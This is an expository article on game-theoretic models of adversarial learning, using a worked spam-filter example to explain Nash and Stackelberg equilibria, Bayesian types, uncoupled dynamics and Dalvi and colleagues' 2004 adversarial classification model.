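# Who must know whose payoffs in adversarial learning games

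## Payoff functions, equilibrium, and what a player can know

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with opponents who deliberately change data to mislead a trained system. Spam filtering is the standard example. An email provider trains a classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, on messages that people have already labelled. This works only if future mail resembles past mail, and spammers have a strong incentive to change theirs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers fooled early filters by adding harmless words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, then found new tricks once the filters caught up. The same problem arises in fraud detection and intrusion detection.

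Dalvi and colleagues treated this contest as a game in the mathematical sense, and many researchers have followed them. Game theory is used to work out what two parties will do when each one's result depends on both their choices, which requires specifying what each party wants. But a spammer keeps its profit margins to itself, and a provider may have only a rough idea of how much it minds a customer's invoice going to the junk folder. Still, at least one player in the model has to know some player's aims before anyone can compute a solution. Who has to know them, and how precisely, depends a good deal on who moves first and what the players can see.

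### Two filters and a spammer

The defender, also called the learner, data miner or classifier in some papers, trains and deploys the classifier. The attacker, also called the adversary, spammer or data generator, changes data to fool the classifier. A payoff function gives a player's gain or loss for every pair of moves. Some papers instead use a cost function, which is a payoff function with the sign reversed. When players randomise, they evaluate their choices by average payoff, and the definition in *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) requires the expected value of the payoff function to reflect how the player ranks gambles.

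In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, the defender can deploy a Light or a Strict spam filter. The attacker can Disguise its spam as ordinary mail or Switch from email to another channel, such as text messages. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Disguise | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Strict** | −3, 0 | −3, 1 |

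Disguised spam gets past the Light filter, so the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains 2. The Strict filter stops it but discards so much legitimate mail that the defender loses 3 whether or not any spam arrives. Switching earns the attacker *s* = 1 under either filter. A lot will depend on *s*, which appears only in the attacker's payoff.

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move of the opponent. The attacker's best response to Light is Disguise (2 against 1), and its best response to Strict is Switch (1 against 0). The defender's best response is Light in either case, since −2 and 0 both beat −3. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing its own move alone. This game has exactly one, Light with Disguise, where the defender gets −2 and the attacker 2. Allowing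 the players to randomise adds no further equilibria, because Light beats Strict against anything the attacker might do. (Game theorists say that Light strictly dominates Strict.)

If the two players choose at the same time, the defender can find its equilibrium move without knowing the attacker's payoffs. The attacker can tell from its own payoffs only that Disguise will yield either 2 or 0. If it also knows the defender's payoff function and trusts the defender to act on it, the attacker can work out that the filter will be Light. For this it needs only the ranking of the defender's payoffs, not their exact values.

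A player who knows from experience how opponents act doesn't even need to know how they rank the outcomes. Osborne's chapter presents Nash equilibrium as a steady state in which members of large populations play the same game repeatedly against changing opponents, and each knows from experience what the other side does. For example, a spammer that has met only Light filters for a year can disguise its messages without knowing why providers prefer those filters.

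### Committing to a mix

The simultaneous game is not always the natural model. As Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, point out, a provider releases its spam filter as soon as the email service starts, and spammers can study the filter by sending it messages to label. That makes the defender a leader and the attacker a follower. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader picks its best move, allowing for the best response of a follower who sees that move. (Other models in this literature make the attacker the leader.)

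If the defender can only choose one filter and show it, it gains nothing by leading. The follower responds to Light with Disguise, which gives the defender −2, and to Strict with Switch, which gives it −3, so the defender stays with Light. But a leader may be able to commit to a probability mix. A commitment is a binding choice made before the follower acts. Here, the defender commits to applying the Strict filter to each incoming message with probability *p* and the Light filter otherwise.

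*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a general method for finding the best such commitment. For each possible reply by the follower, the method finds the leader's best mix among those that make that reply a best response, then compares the results. The example takes two short calculations.

Disguising earns the attacker 2(1 − *p*) on average, so Disguise is a best response as long as 2(1 − *p*) is at least *s*. In that case the defender gets −2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, which is −2 − *p*. Being strict more often lowers this payoff, so the defender's best choice is *p* = 0, which again gives −2.

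Switch is a best response when 2(1 − *p*) ≤ *s*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *s*/2. The defender then gets −3*p*, so it does best with the smallest *p* that meets this condition. With *s* = 1, that is *p* = 1/2, which gives the defender −1.5.

The defender therefore runs the Strict filter half the time. This earns it half a point more than the Nash equilibrium and lowers the attacker's payoff from 2 to 1. In a similar example from Conitzer, a leader with a dominant move gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to the other move, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mix. In the spam example, only committing to a mix helps the defender.

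The attacker now has to know *p* and its own payoffs. It no longer needs the defender's payoffs, because the filter is already in place. The defender could ignore the attacker's payoffs in the simultaneous game, but now it must know *s* to find *p*.

A wrong guess about *s* can hurt the defender. A defender who believes *s* is 1.2 when it is really 1 sets *p* = 0.4. Disguising still earns the attacker 1.2, so the attacker carries on and the defender ends up with −2.4, which is worse than if it had never tried to commit. Guessing 0.8 instead, an equal error in the other direction, gives *p* = 0.6 and a payoff of −1.8. The defender is stricter than necessary, but the attacker leaves. Conitzer notes that optimal commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium, given a suitable treatment of ties. That result holds for a leader who computes with the follower's real payoffs,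 so a defender with a bad estimate of *s* can't count on it.

### What the attacker has to see

Conitzer's notion of commitment requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower, before moving, sees what the leader has committed to. Both conditions matter here. Once the attacker has switched to text messages, the defender would prefer to turn the Strict filter off and get a payoff of 0. An attacker who expects this will stay with email, so announcing *p* = 1/2 without being bound to it achieves nothing.

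This kind of model also requires that the follower, here the attacker, observe the leader's mixed strategy without knowing which move the random draw has produced, as *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) states. If the spammer could tell which filter was running at any moment, it would disguise its messages under Light and switch under Strict, and at *p* = 1/2 the defender would average −2.5.

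In practice the attacker has to estimate *p* by sending test messages and counting the results. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines followers who learn the leader's mix from a finite number of observations, and finds cases in which the textbook commitment does badly and its advantage can vanish. The same thing happens in the spam example. Suppose the attacker probes an odd number of times and treats the observed share of Strict results as the true *p*. If *p* = 1/2, that share falls below one half exactly half the time, and the attacker then disguises and the defender gets −2.5. Otherwise the defender gets −1.5. The average is −2, so the whole benefit of committing is lost. A defender who expects this should choose a *p* somewhat above one half.

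At *p* = 1/2 the attacker earns 1 either way, and the figure of −1.5 assumes that it then does what suits the defender. An equilibrium with this convention is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes as the most widely used solution concept for Stackelberg games. The usual defence of the convention is that the leader can nearly always get almost the same result without it by changing the commitment slightly. At *p* = 0.51, for example, the attacker strictly prefers to switch, and the defender gets −1.53. If ties went against the defender instead, the game would have no best commitment, because from any *p* above one half the defender could always do better by moving closer to one half. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) mentions both the defence and the fact that this pessimistic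 version of the equilibrium does not always exist.

The exact optimum is still a fragile recommendation. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either a single move, which is stable, or a mix of moves, which is unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The spam example is unstable, since the leader gets −1.5 from one reply and −2.5 from the other. The leader can break the tie by moving slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, but Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays too close to that point remains exposed to a follower who is slightly careless about its own interests. Even perfect knowledge of *s* is therefore not quite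 enough for the defender, who also has to trust the attacker to act on *s* precisely.

### When one payoff function reveals the other

The problem of *s* disappears in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs add up to the same number (zero, in a zero-sum game) whatever the players do. A defender who knows its own payoffs therefore also knows the attacker's. In all other games, called general-sum, the payoffs need not be opposites, and a player can infer little about the other's payoffs from its own.

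A player who knows nothing about its opponent can still play a maximin strategy, the move or mix of moves whose worst-case payoff is highest. To find it, the player needs only its own payoff function. In two-player zero-sum games, playing this way loses nothing against a competent opponent. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies, as Conitzer explains, that the maximin strategies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies, and they are also the best mixes to commit to. For example, announcing in advance that you will play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability neither helps nor hurts you.

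The example is not a zero-sum game, although some papers model spam as one for this reason. The payoffs in the table's cells add up to 0, 1, −3 and −2, mostly because legitimate mail in the junk folder hurts the provider without benefiting the spammer. A defender who wrongly assumed that the attacker's payoffs were the negative of its own would conclude that nothing can drive the attacker away, choose Light, and get −2. It would avoid the −2.4 of a misjudged commitment but miss the better payoff of −1.5.

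The attacker's maximin strategy is Switch, which guarantees it 1. If the defender plays Light, Switch is a mistake because Disguise would earn the attacker 2. An attacker that knows nothing about the defender's payoffs and can't observe the filter might well make this mistake, which gives the defender 0, its best result in the table. In this game, the defender can gain more from the attacker's ignorance than from any commitment.

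### Four things to know about an opponent

The claim that an attacker knows the defender, or that a defender knows the attacker, can refer to at least four things: the opponent's move, its payoff function, the data it works from, or how it would respond to a given move. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them.

The defender's move is the deployed model (the filter with all its trained settings), or the probability *p* if the defender mixes. An attacker who knows this move can compute its best response with no other information about the defender. The defender may or may not be able to tell whether incoming spam is disguised.

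A payoff function represents a player's aims. Knowing the payoff functions helps a player predict a move it cannot see, but it isn't always enough. In an example from Osborne, two players each choose B or C. Each gets 1 if both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and nothing otherwise. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so a player can know every payoff and still not know what the other will do.

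Data matters because a classifier is built from the messages it was trained on. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, divides what an attacker may know into the training data, the features (the properties of a message that the filter uses), the learning algorithm together with the objective function it minimises, and the trained parameters. The defender's aims enter this list only through the objective function, which may be a fair proxy for what the provider cares about or may leave out, for example, a customer's anger over a missing invoice. The list covers only the attacker's knowledge, but the defender also needs to know what spam looks like before the spammer alters it. Zhou and colleagues note that the defender in Dalvi and colleagues' model assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the training set.

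An attacker can use data to approximate the defender's move without knowing the defender's payoffs as such. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) considers an attacker who knows the type of classifier and its features but has neither the trained filter nor the training data. Such an attacker can collect legitimate and spam emails from another source, train a surrogate (its own approximation of the filter) on them, and use the surrogate to work out how to disguise its spam. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) makes a similar assumption about attackers who cannot even query the real system.

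Knowledge of the opponent's responses is what a leader really needs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* defines, for each reply of the follower, the set of leader strategies that make this reply a best response. For Switch in the spam example, that set is every *p* from one half upwards. A defender who knows this interval can find its best commitment, and the interval contains much less than the attacker's payoff function does. An attacker that earns 200 or 0 by disguising and 100 by switching would give exactly the same interval. So would one with payoffs of 5, 3 and 4. The defender might therefore locate the threshold by trying different values of *p* and watching when the spam stops. Each such trial is a response query: the defender makes a move and observes the reply without ever seeing the payoffs behind it. (This does presume that the attacker replies honestly.)

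### Complete information and perfect information

Game theory has two standard, similar-sounding terms for what players know. A game has complete information when every player knows every player's payoff function and the rest of the rules. It has perfect information when every player sees the earlier moves. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned in a footnote that the two distinctions "must not be confused", but they often are. Li and colleagues report that some of the literature uses "incomplete" and "imperfect" interchangeably. Go has both complete and perfect information, since the rules are explicit and the stones are visible on the board. Poker has complete but imperfect information, since the players know what a winning hand is worth but cannot see each other's cards.

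The spam example can take either form. If both sides know the whole payoff table but choose simultaneously, information is complete but imperfect. If the attacker sees *p* but the defender doesn't know *s*, the attacker can observe the earlier move, but information is incomplete because the defender doesn't know all the payoffs.

Complete information usually comes with the stronger assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Harsanyi explained that this chain matters because what I do depends on what I think your payoffs are, what I think you believe mine are, and what I think you think about that. His solution was to give the players probability distributions over whatever they don't know. In the resulting Bayesian game, each player has a private type that determines its payoffs, and the others hold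 a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible types. The spam example requires much less than common knowledge. With simultaneous moves, the attacker has to know how the defender ranks the two filters, and with commitment, the defender has to know *s*. Neither player needs to know what the other knows about payoffs, provided that each trusts the other to pursue its own interests.

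Papers on adversarial learning have not always distinguished knowledge of payoffs from knowledge of the model. Dalvi and colleagues list "Complete Information" as their first assumption. Under it, both players know all the costs and utilities on both sides, which is what game theorists mean by the term, but they also know the defender's trained model, down to its individual probabilities. The model is the defender's move and a summary of its data. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic a year later, but they were objecting to the attacker's "perfect knowledge of the classifier". Their attacker learns about the deployed model by sending it queries. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* likewise uses "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. Such an attacker may still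 not know the defender's payoffs, such as how much a lost invoice costs the provider.

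## 1967 to 2003: what game theory proved about knowing the opponent's payoffs

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided the players can randomise. Whether an equilibrium exists depends only on the payoffs. In the spam example, Light with Disguise is the equilibrium even if the attacker has never considered the defender's payoffs. But what the players know does affect whether they reach an equilibrium.

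Nash's doctoral thesis suggested two ways of getting there. Players who know the whole game can reason their way to the equilibrium, and players who know much less may find it through experience. Later work established what each of these requires, and Harsanyi added a method for players who have only beliefs about each other's payoffs. (Even a player who knows everything may be unable to do the sums. Li and colleagues report that approximating an equilibrium is computationally hard in general-sum games, even with two players. In a game with four cells this isn't a worry.)

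### An attacker who gets the defender's payoffs wrong

Let *c* be what the Strict filter costs the defender, which is 3 in the original table. Suppose the players move simultaneously and the attacker wrongly believes that *c* is 1. It then thinks it is playing this game:

| | Disguise | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Strict** | −1, 0 | −1, 1 |

Light no longer dominates, and in every cell one player would want to change its move, so the only equilibrium has both players randomising. If the attacker disguises with probability *q*, Light gives the defender −2*q* and Strict gives it −1, so the defender is indifferent at *q* = 1/2. The attacker is indifferent when the filter is Strict half the time. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore chooses Disguise and Switch with equal probability.

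The real defender, for whom *c* is 3, plays Light. The attacker earns 1.5 on average instead of the 2 it would have earned with correct knowledge, and the defender gets −1 instead of −2.

Smaller mistakes about *c* reduce the attacker's payoff less. For any believed *c* between 0 and 2, the attacker computes *q* = *c*/2 and gets a payoff of 1 + *c*/2 against Light. Above 2, Light dominates and the attacker always disguises, so an attacker who believes that *c* is 2.1 or 10 does as well as one who knows the truth. The attacker only needs to know whether *c* is greater than 2. The mistake is also harmless if the attacker can see the filter before moving.

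### Reasoning to an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked how little players have to know for their play to be in equilibrium. They first observe that if each player is rational, meaning that it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and knows its own payoff function and the other's move, then their moves form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs, or even that the other is rational. The spammer who has met only Light filters for a year is in this position.

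Without such a history, a player in a simultaneous game has only a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the opponent's moves. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret mixed strategies as conjectures, so the defender picks one filter, and the fifty-fifty mix describes the attacker's uncertainty about which one. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that, in a two-player game, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both payoff functions, each knows that the other is rational, and each knows the other's conjecture. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1.

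To prove this, suppose the defender thinks the attacker might choose disguise. The defender knows the attacker's payoffs, knows what the attacker expects of the filter, and knows that the attacker is rational. Disguise must then be a best response to what the attacker expects, since otherwise the defender would have ruled it out. The same holds for every move that either player thinks the other might make, so the pair of conjectures is an equilibrium.

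Aumann and Brandenburger state that their conditions can't be relaxed, and small variations on the spam example show why. In the first, the attacker wrongly believes that *c*, a number in the defender's payoffs, is 1. The attacker expects the two filters with equal probability, and the defender expects Disguise and Switch with equal probability. Each knows what the other expects and that the other is rational. Their beliefs are consistent, because the attacker thinks the defender is indifferent between the filters, and the defender knows that the attacker is indifferent between its own moves. But the attacker's mistake about *c* is enough to keep this pair of conjectures from being an equilibrium of the real game.

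Now let the attacker know that *c* is 3 but suspect the provider of bad judgement. It sees a 60% chance that the provider will run the Strict filter against its own interests. Disguising would earn 0.8 on average, so the attacker switches. The defender knows all this, expects Switch, and runs the Light filter. Both players are in fact rational, and both know the payoffs and the conjectures, but Light with Switch isn't an equilibrium. For the theorem to apply, the players must know that they are both rational. (The defender gets 0 here, so a reputation for bad judgement can pay.)

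Knowledge of conjectures matters most when a game has several equilibria. In Osborne's game, two players want to make the same choice, and both prefer C to B. One may play B because it expects the other to play B, while the other plays C because it expects C. Both then get nothing, even though they know all the payoffs and know that they are both rational.

None of these conditions requires common knowledge, which many game theorists had considered essential. Aumann had written in 1987 that the analysis is incoherent unless the model is common knowledge among the players. He and Brandenburger withdrew that claim in the 1995 paper.

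Common knowledge matters when there are three or more players, such as a provider and two spammers. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if the coins match. Matt can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 or nothing. In equilibrium the two coins are independent and fair, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should decline it. But Matt may think that the coins match three times in four while still regarding each coin as fair. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs in which all three players know each other's conjectures and agree about how each individual will play, yet these conjectures are not an equilibrium. To exclude such cases, they require that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players share a common prior, which means that their probabilities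 differ only because they have learned different things.

Even with two players, knowing a rival's conjecture is a strong assumption. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know which statistics the salesman has seen about customers' bargaining, and so know what he expects of her, though they don't put much weight on the example. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* questions the common prior and other assumptions, and finds justifications of this kind for Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory.

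### Unknown payoffs as types

An attacker who doesn't know the defender's payoffs usually has some beliefs about them. Harsanyi's types provide a way to model these beliefs without following an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Before play begins, chance draws the players' types from a probability distribution that both players know, and each player sees only its own type. What the players didn't know about the rules is now a chance move they haven't seen. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

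A type covers more than payoffs. In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, each firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about the other firm. The method can also handle doubts about which moves a player has. If a spammer may have no way of sending text messages, we can model this as a spammer who may find texting ruinously expensive, so that *s* has a very low value for that type.

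In the spam example, suppose a share *r* of providers have *c* = 1 and the rest have *c* = 3. The attacker knows *r* but can't tell which kind of provider it is facing. Providers with *c* = 3 always run the Light filter. If *r* is below one half, fewer than half the filters can be Strict, so the attacker disguises its spam whatever the providers with *c* = 1 do. They respond by running the Strict filter.

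This no longer works if *r* is above one half. If the attacker always disguised, the providers with *c* = 1 would all run the Strict filter, and the attacker would do better not to disguise. If it never disguised, those providers would all go back to Light. In equilibrium, the attacker disguises half the time, and these providers run Strict just often enough that half of all filters are Strict.

Against a provider with *c* = 3, the attacker therefore earns 2 if *r* is below one half and 1.5 if it is above. A rough belief can earn the attacker as much as exact knowledge if it falls on the right side of one half.

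The provider with *c* = 1 has a harder problem because it has to know the attacker's beliefs. Its best filter depends on how often the attacker disguises, which depends on what the attacker believes about providers. The common prior provides this knowledge by assuming that both sides know *r*. If each side had its own estimate of *r*, the provider would have to estimate the attacker's estimate, which would restart the chain that Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

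A common prior is a stronger assumption than the types themselves. Aumann and Brandenburger cite a 1985 result by Mertens and Zamir that types can represent any coherent hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, so assuming types alone rules out very little. A common prior rules out, for example, the misjudging attacker, who is certain that *c* is 1 when the defender knows that *c* is 3. No shared prior that allowed for a cost of 3 in this situation could have led the attacker to that certainty. Harsanyi argued in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* for assuming a common prior unless there is a special reason not to, but he also extended the theory to players without one.

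In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, he had already considered how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. The defender in the spam example might do this by playing down complaints about lost invoices, since it gains a full point when the attacker underestimates *c* as 1. Later work on classifiers used Bayesian games mostly for the opposite problem, where the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs.

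### Adjusting without knowing why

Players might also act without any beliefs about each other's aims. A provider could adjust its filter every week to recent spam, and spammers could adjust to recent filters. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, examined whether this kind of adjustment reliably reaches an equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell call a process uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. Player *i* changes its strategy at the rate *F*ᵢ(*x*; *u*ᵢ), where *x* lists everyone's current strategies and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s own payoff function. A player may thus observe the others' strategies, including mixed strategies, and respond in any way, sensible or not. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it.

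Their theorem concerns smooth processes in games with a single equilibrium, and requires small disturbances near the equilibrium to die away. They prove that no uncoupled process can guarantee convergence across a family of games, even if the family contains only tiny variations on one game. If the players knew everyone's payoffs, each could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

The spam game with *c* = 1 shows the main idea of the proof. For values of *c* and *s* near 1, the only equilibrium is *p* = 1 − *s*/2 and *q* = *c*/2, where *p* is again the probability of the Strict filter. Each player's equilibrium mix therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs, so neither player can work out its own mix from its own payoffs.

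Suppose that *c* and *s* are both 1, the filter is Strict exactly half the time, and the attacker disguises 52% of its spam. That is slightly too much, since the equilibrium is 50%. But if *c* were 1.04, 52% would be the equilibrium, and a process that converges for every game in the family would have to leave the attacker there. The attacker can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also stay there when *c* is 1. The same argument applies at 49% or 51%, so the attacker's rule doesn't correct its error as long as the filter is Strict half the time. Likewise, the defender's rule doesn't correct the defender's error while the attacker disguises half its spam.

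The Jacobian matrix records how strongly each player's rate of change responds to a small shift in each player's strategy. Its two diagonal entries, which record each player's response to their own shifts, are zero. Small disturbances reliably die away only if all the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how disturbances grow or shrink, have negative real parts. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so their real parts can't all be negative. Each player responds only to the other's deviation from equilibrium, and their strategies can circle the equilibrium without settling.

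Hart and Mas-Colell give this argument for a three-player game in which each player wants to mismatch the next, and note that it extends to other equilibria in which every player mixes, given suitable neighbouring games. With three players the conclusion is stronger, because some disturbances must grow. They also prove the theorem for a two-player game with a continuous range of moves, which is closer to a classifier with adjustable settings. Near the equilibrium, each player wants to be twice as far from the centre as the other. If one player stands still, the other must move towards its best response, and the two drive each other outwards.

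Earlier results of this kind, going back to Shapley in 1964, assumed that players always adjust in a direction that improves their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume this, so they can trace the failure to the missing information. They also contrast their theorem with Aumann and Brandenburger's opening observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' strategies need no other information to be in equilibrium. Uncoupled players have the same information, but the theorem shows that it doesn't guarantee they will reach equilibrium.

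### What adjustment can still achieve

Uncoupled players can reach a weaker goal called correlated equilibrium. The definition uses an imaginary coordinator, who draws a pair of moves at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell had published a procedure in 2000 that needs no real coordinator and is based on regret. A player looks back at the occasions when it made its current move, works out how much more another move would have earned, and switches with a probability that rises with the difference. The player needs only its own payoffs and a record of the other's moves. If all players follow the procedure, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

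In the spam game with *c* = 1, that set has only one member. Let LD be the probability that the coordinator recommends Light and Disguise, SS the probability of Strict and Switch, and so on. The defender obeys "Light" only if LS ≥ LD, and "Strict" only if SD ≥ SS. The attacker obeys "Disguise" only if LD ≥ SD, and "Switch" only if SS ≥ LS. Therefore LS ≥ LD ≥ SD ≥ SS ≥ LS, so all four probabilities equal 1/4, as in the Nash equilibrium. Over a long enough period, a provider and a spammer who know nothing of each other's payoffs can therefore match the equilibrium on average, even if their play never stabilizes from week to week.

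In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players can also find an equilibrium by experimenting at random, provided they have some memory. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, remembering the last two periods is enough for play to converge to one with probability 1. For example, each player might repeat its move if neither player changed its move over the last two periods and its own move was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Eventually both players happen to play the equilibrium twice in a row, and then they stay there. This amounts to a search through all possible combinations of moves, so it could take extremely long for a filter with thousands of settings.

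Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to some families of games. Some uncoupled processes are guaranteed to converge in two-player zero-sum games and in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated moves. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that knowing a game belongs to such a family may reveal something about the other players' payoffs, as it does in zero-sum games.

Players can solve the original spam example, with *c* = 3, by elimination. The defender moves to Light because of its own payoffs, and the attacker moves to Disguise after seeing more and more Light filters. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs. If *c* were 1, the same players following the same rules could keep cycling between strategies.

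## 2004 and 2005: full knowledge on both sides, then an attacker who learns by asking

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues gave both players complete information but did not compute a Nash equilibrium. Their attacker knows the defender's payoffs exactly but still wrongly predicts what the defender will do. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who doesn't know the filter at first and learns about it by sending test messages. Their model doesn't include the defender's payoffs.

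### Payoffs on both sides

In the 2004 model, a message is a list of features *x*, such as which words it contains, together with its true class *y*, spam or legitimate. The attacker turns each spam message *x* into *A*(*x*) and leaves legitimate mail alone. The filter sees only the altered message and returns a verdict *C*(*A*(*x*)), which is either to block or to pass. The defender's payoff is the average over all messages of

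*u*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *m*(*x*),

where *u* is the value of the verdict given the true class, and *m* is the cost of measuring the features that the filter uses. For spam, *m* is close to zero. The attacker's payoff is the average of

*v*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *w*(*x*, *A*(*x*)),

where *v* is what it earns from the verdict and *w* is the cost of the changes. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it no longer sells anything has let *w* grow too large.

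This is a general-sum game, so neither player's payoffs reveal the other's, and the model has to supply that knowledge by assumption. Dalvi and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. Both players have complete information and also know the filter that the defender has trained on the original mail.
2. The attacker believes that the defender is unaware of it and will therefore keep using that filter.
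3. The defender believes that the attacker makes the best possible changes against that filter.
4. The attacker has not tampered with the training data.
5. Every change costs something, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps.

The last assumption reduces the number of original messages the defender has to consider when it sees a suspicious one. Later authors objected to the first. Dalvi and colleagues admit that such mutual knowledge is "unlikely to be the case in practice", although they think each player could make a rough guess. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption unrealistic in security settings, and some later models give the defender only beliefs about the attacker's payoffs.

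The second assumption fits poorly with the first. An attacker who knows the defender's payoffs could work out that the defender has good reason to adapt, but this attacker expects it not to. In Aumann and Brandenburger's terms, the attacker knows the payoffs but has a false conjecture about the defender's move.

### Why they don't solve for an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues have one equilibrium result. If every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But the algorithm needs the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player will know.

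The computation is infeasible in general. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits. The best methods known in 2004 for general-sum games took time exponential in the number of moves in the worst case.

They also doubt that an equilibrium would be the right answer. It assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they consider highly unrealistic for spammers, and the theory offers little guidance on how to play against an opponent who doesn't.

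They therefore replace the equilibrium with a short sequence of moves. The defender trains an ordinary filter, the attacker finds its best response to that filter, and the defender finds its best response to the attacker. As Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, point out, the attacker in this sequence plays against the ordinary filter and not the improved one. (Their own game has the attacker move first, and they solve it for an equilibrium.)

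### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter uses naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. Naive Bayes treats the features of a message as independent of each other within each class. The odds that a message is spam are then the overall odds of spam multiplied by one factor for each feature. The filter blocks the message if these odds exceed a threshold that depends on the defender's payoffs:

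[*u*(pass, legitimate) − *u*(block, legitimate)] / [*u*(block, spam) − *u*(pass, spam)].

In one of the experiments, the defender gets 1 for every correct verdict, −1 for a missed spam and −10 for a blocked legitimate message. The threshold is then 11/2, or 5.5. If the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 50.5.

The attacker looks for the cheapest changes that bring the odds down to the threshold. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, so this becomes an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the attacker changes feature *i* to value *j* and 0 otherwise, let *w*ᵢⱼ be the cost of that change, and let *g*ᵢⱼ be the amount by which it lowers the log odds. The attacker minimises

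Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ subject to Σ *g*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ ≥ gap(*x*),

with at most one new value per feature. Here gap(*x*) is the distance between the log odds of the original message and the log of the threshold. The attacker makes the changes only if they cost less than it gains from getting the message through, which is 20 in the experiments. The problem is NP-hard, but rounding the log odds makes a good approximation quick to compute.

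For example, suppose the odds that a message is spam are 100 to 1. Adding the word "syntax" divides the odds by 8, and adding "seminar" divides them by 4. No other word lowers them more, and each added word costs 1. If the threshold is 5.5, "syntax" alone isn't enough, because it only brings the odds down to 12.5. Adding both words brings them down to about 3, so the filter passes the message and the spammer gains 20 at a cost of 2.

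The attacker uses the defender's payoffs here only to locate the threshold. If it believed the penalty was 100 when it was really 10, it would expect a threshold of 50.5 and add one word, and the defender would block its message. If it made the opposite mistake, it would add one word too many, which would lower its payoff by 1. An attacker that could find the threshold another way wouldn't need the defender's payoffs.

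### The defender's correction

The attacker's changes affect only one of the probabilities that the defender uses, the probability *P*(*x*′ | spam) that a spam message looks like *x*′ when it arrives. The share of spam in the mail and the distribution of legitimate messages stay the same. The defender knows the attacker's costs, so it can work out which originals the attacker would have turned into *x*′, and add up their probabilities:

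*P*′(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

The sum includes *x*′ if the attacker would have left it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter already passes it or because disguising it would cost too much. The defender then applies the same payoffs as before to the corrected probability.

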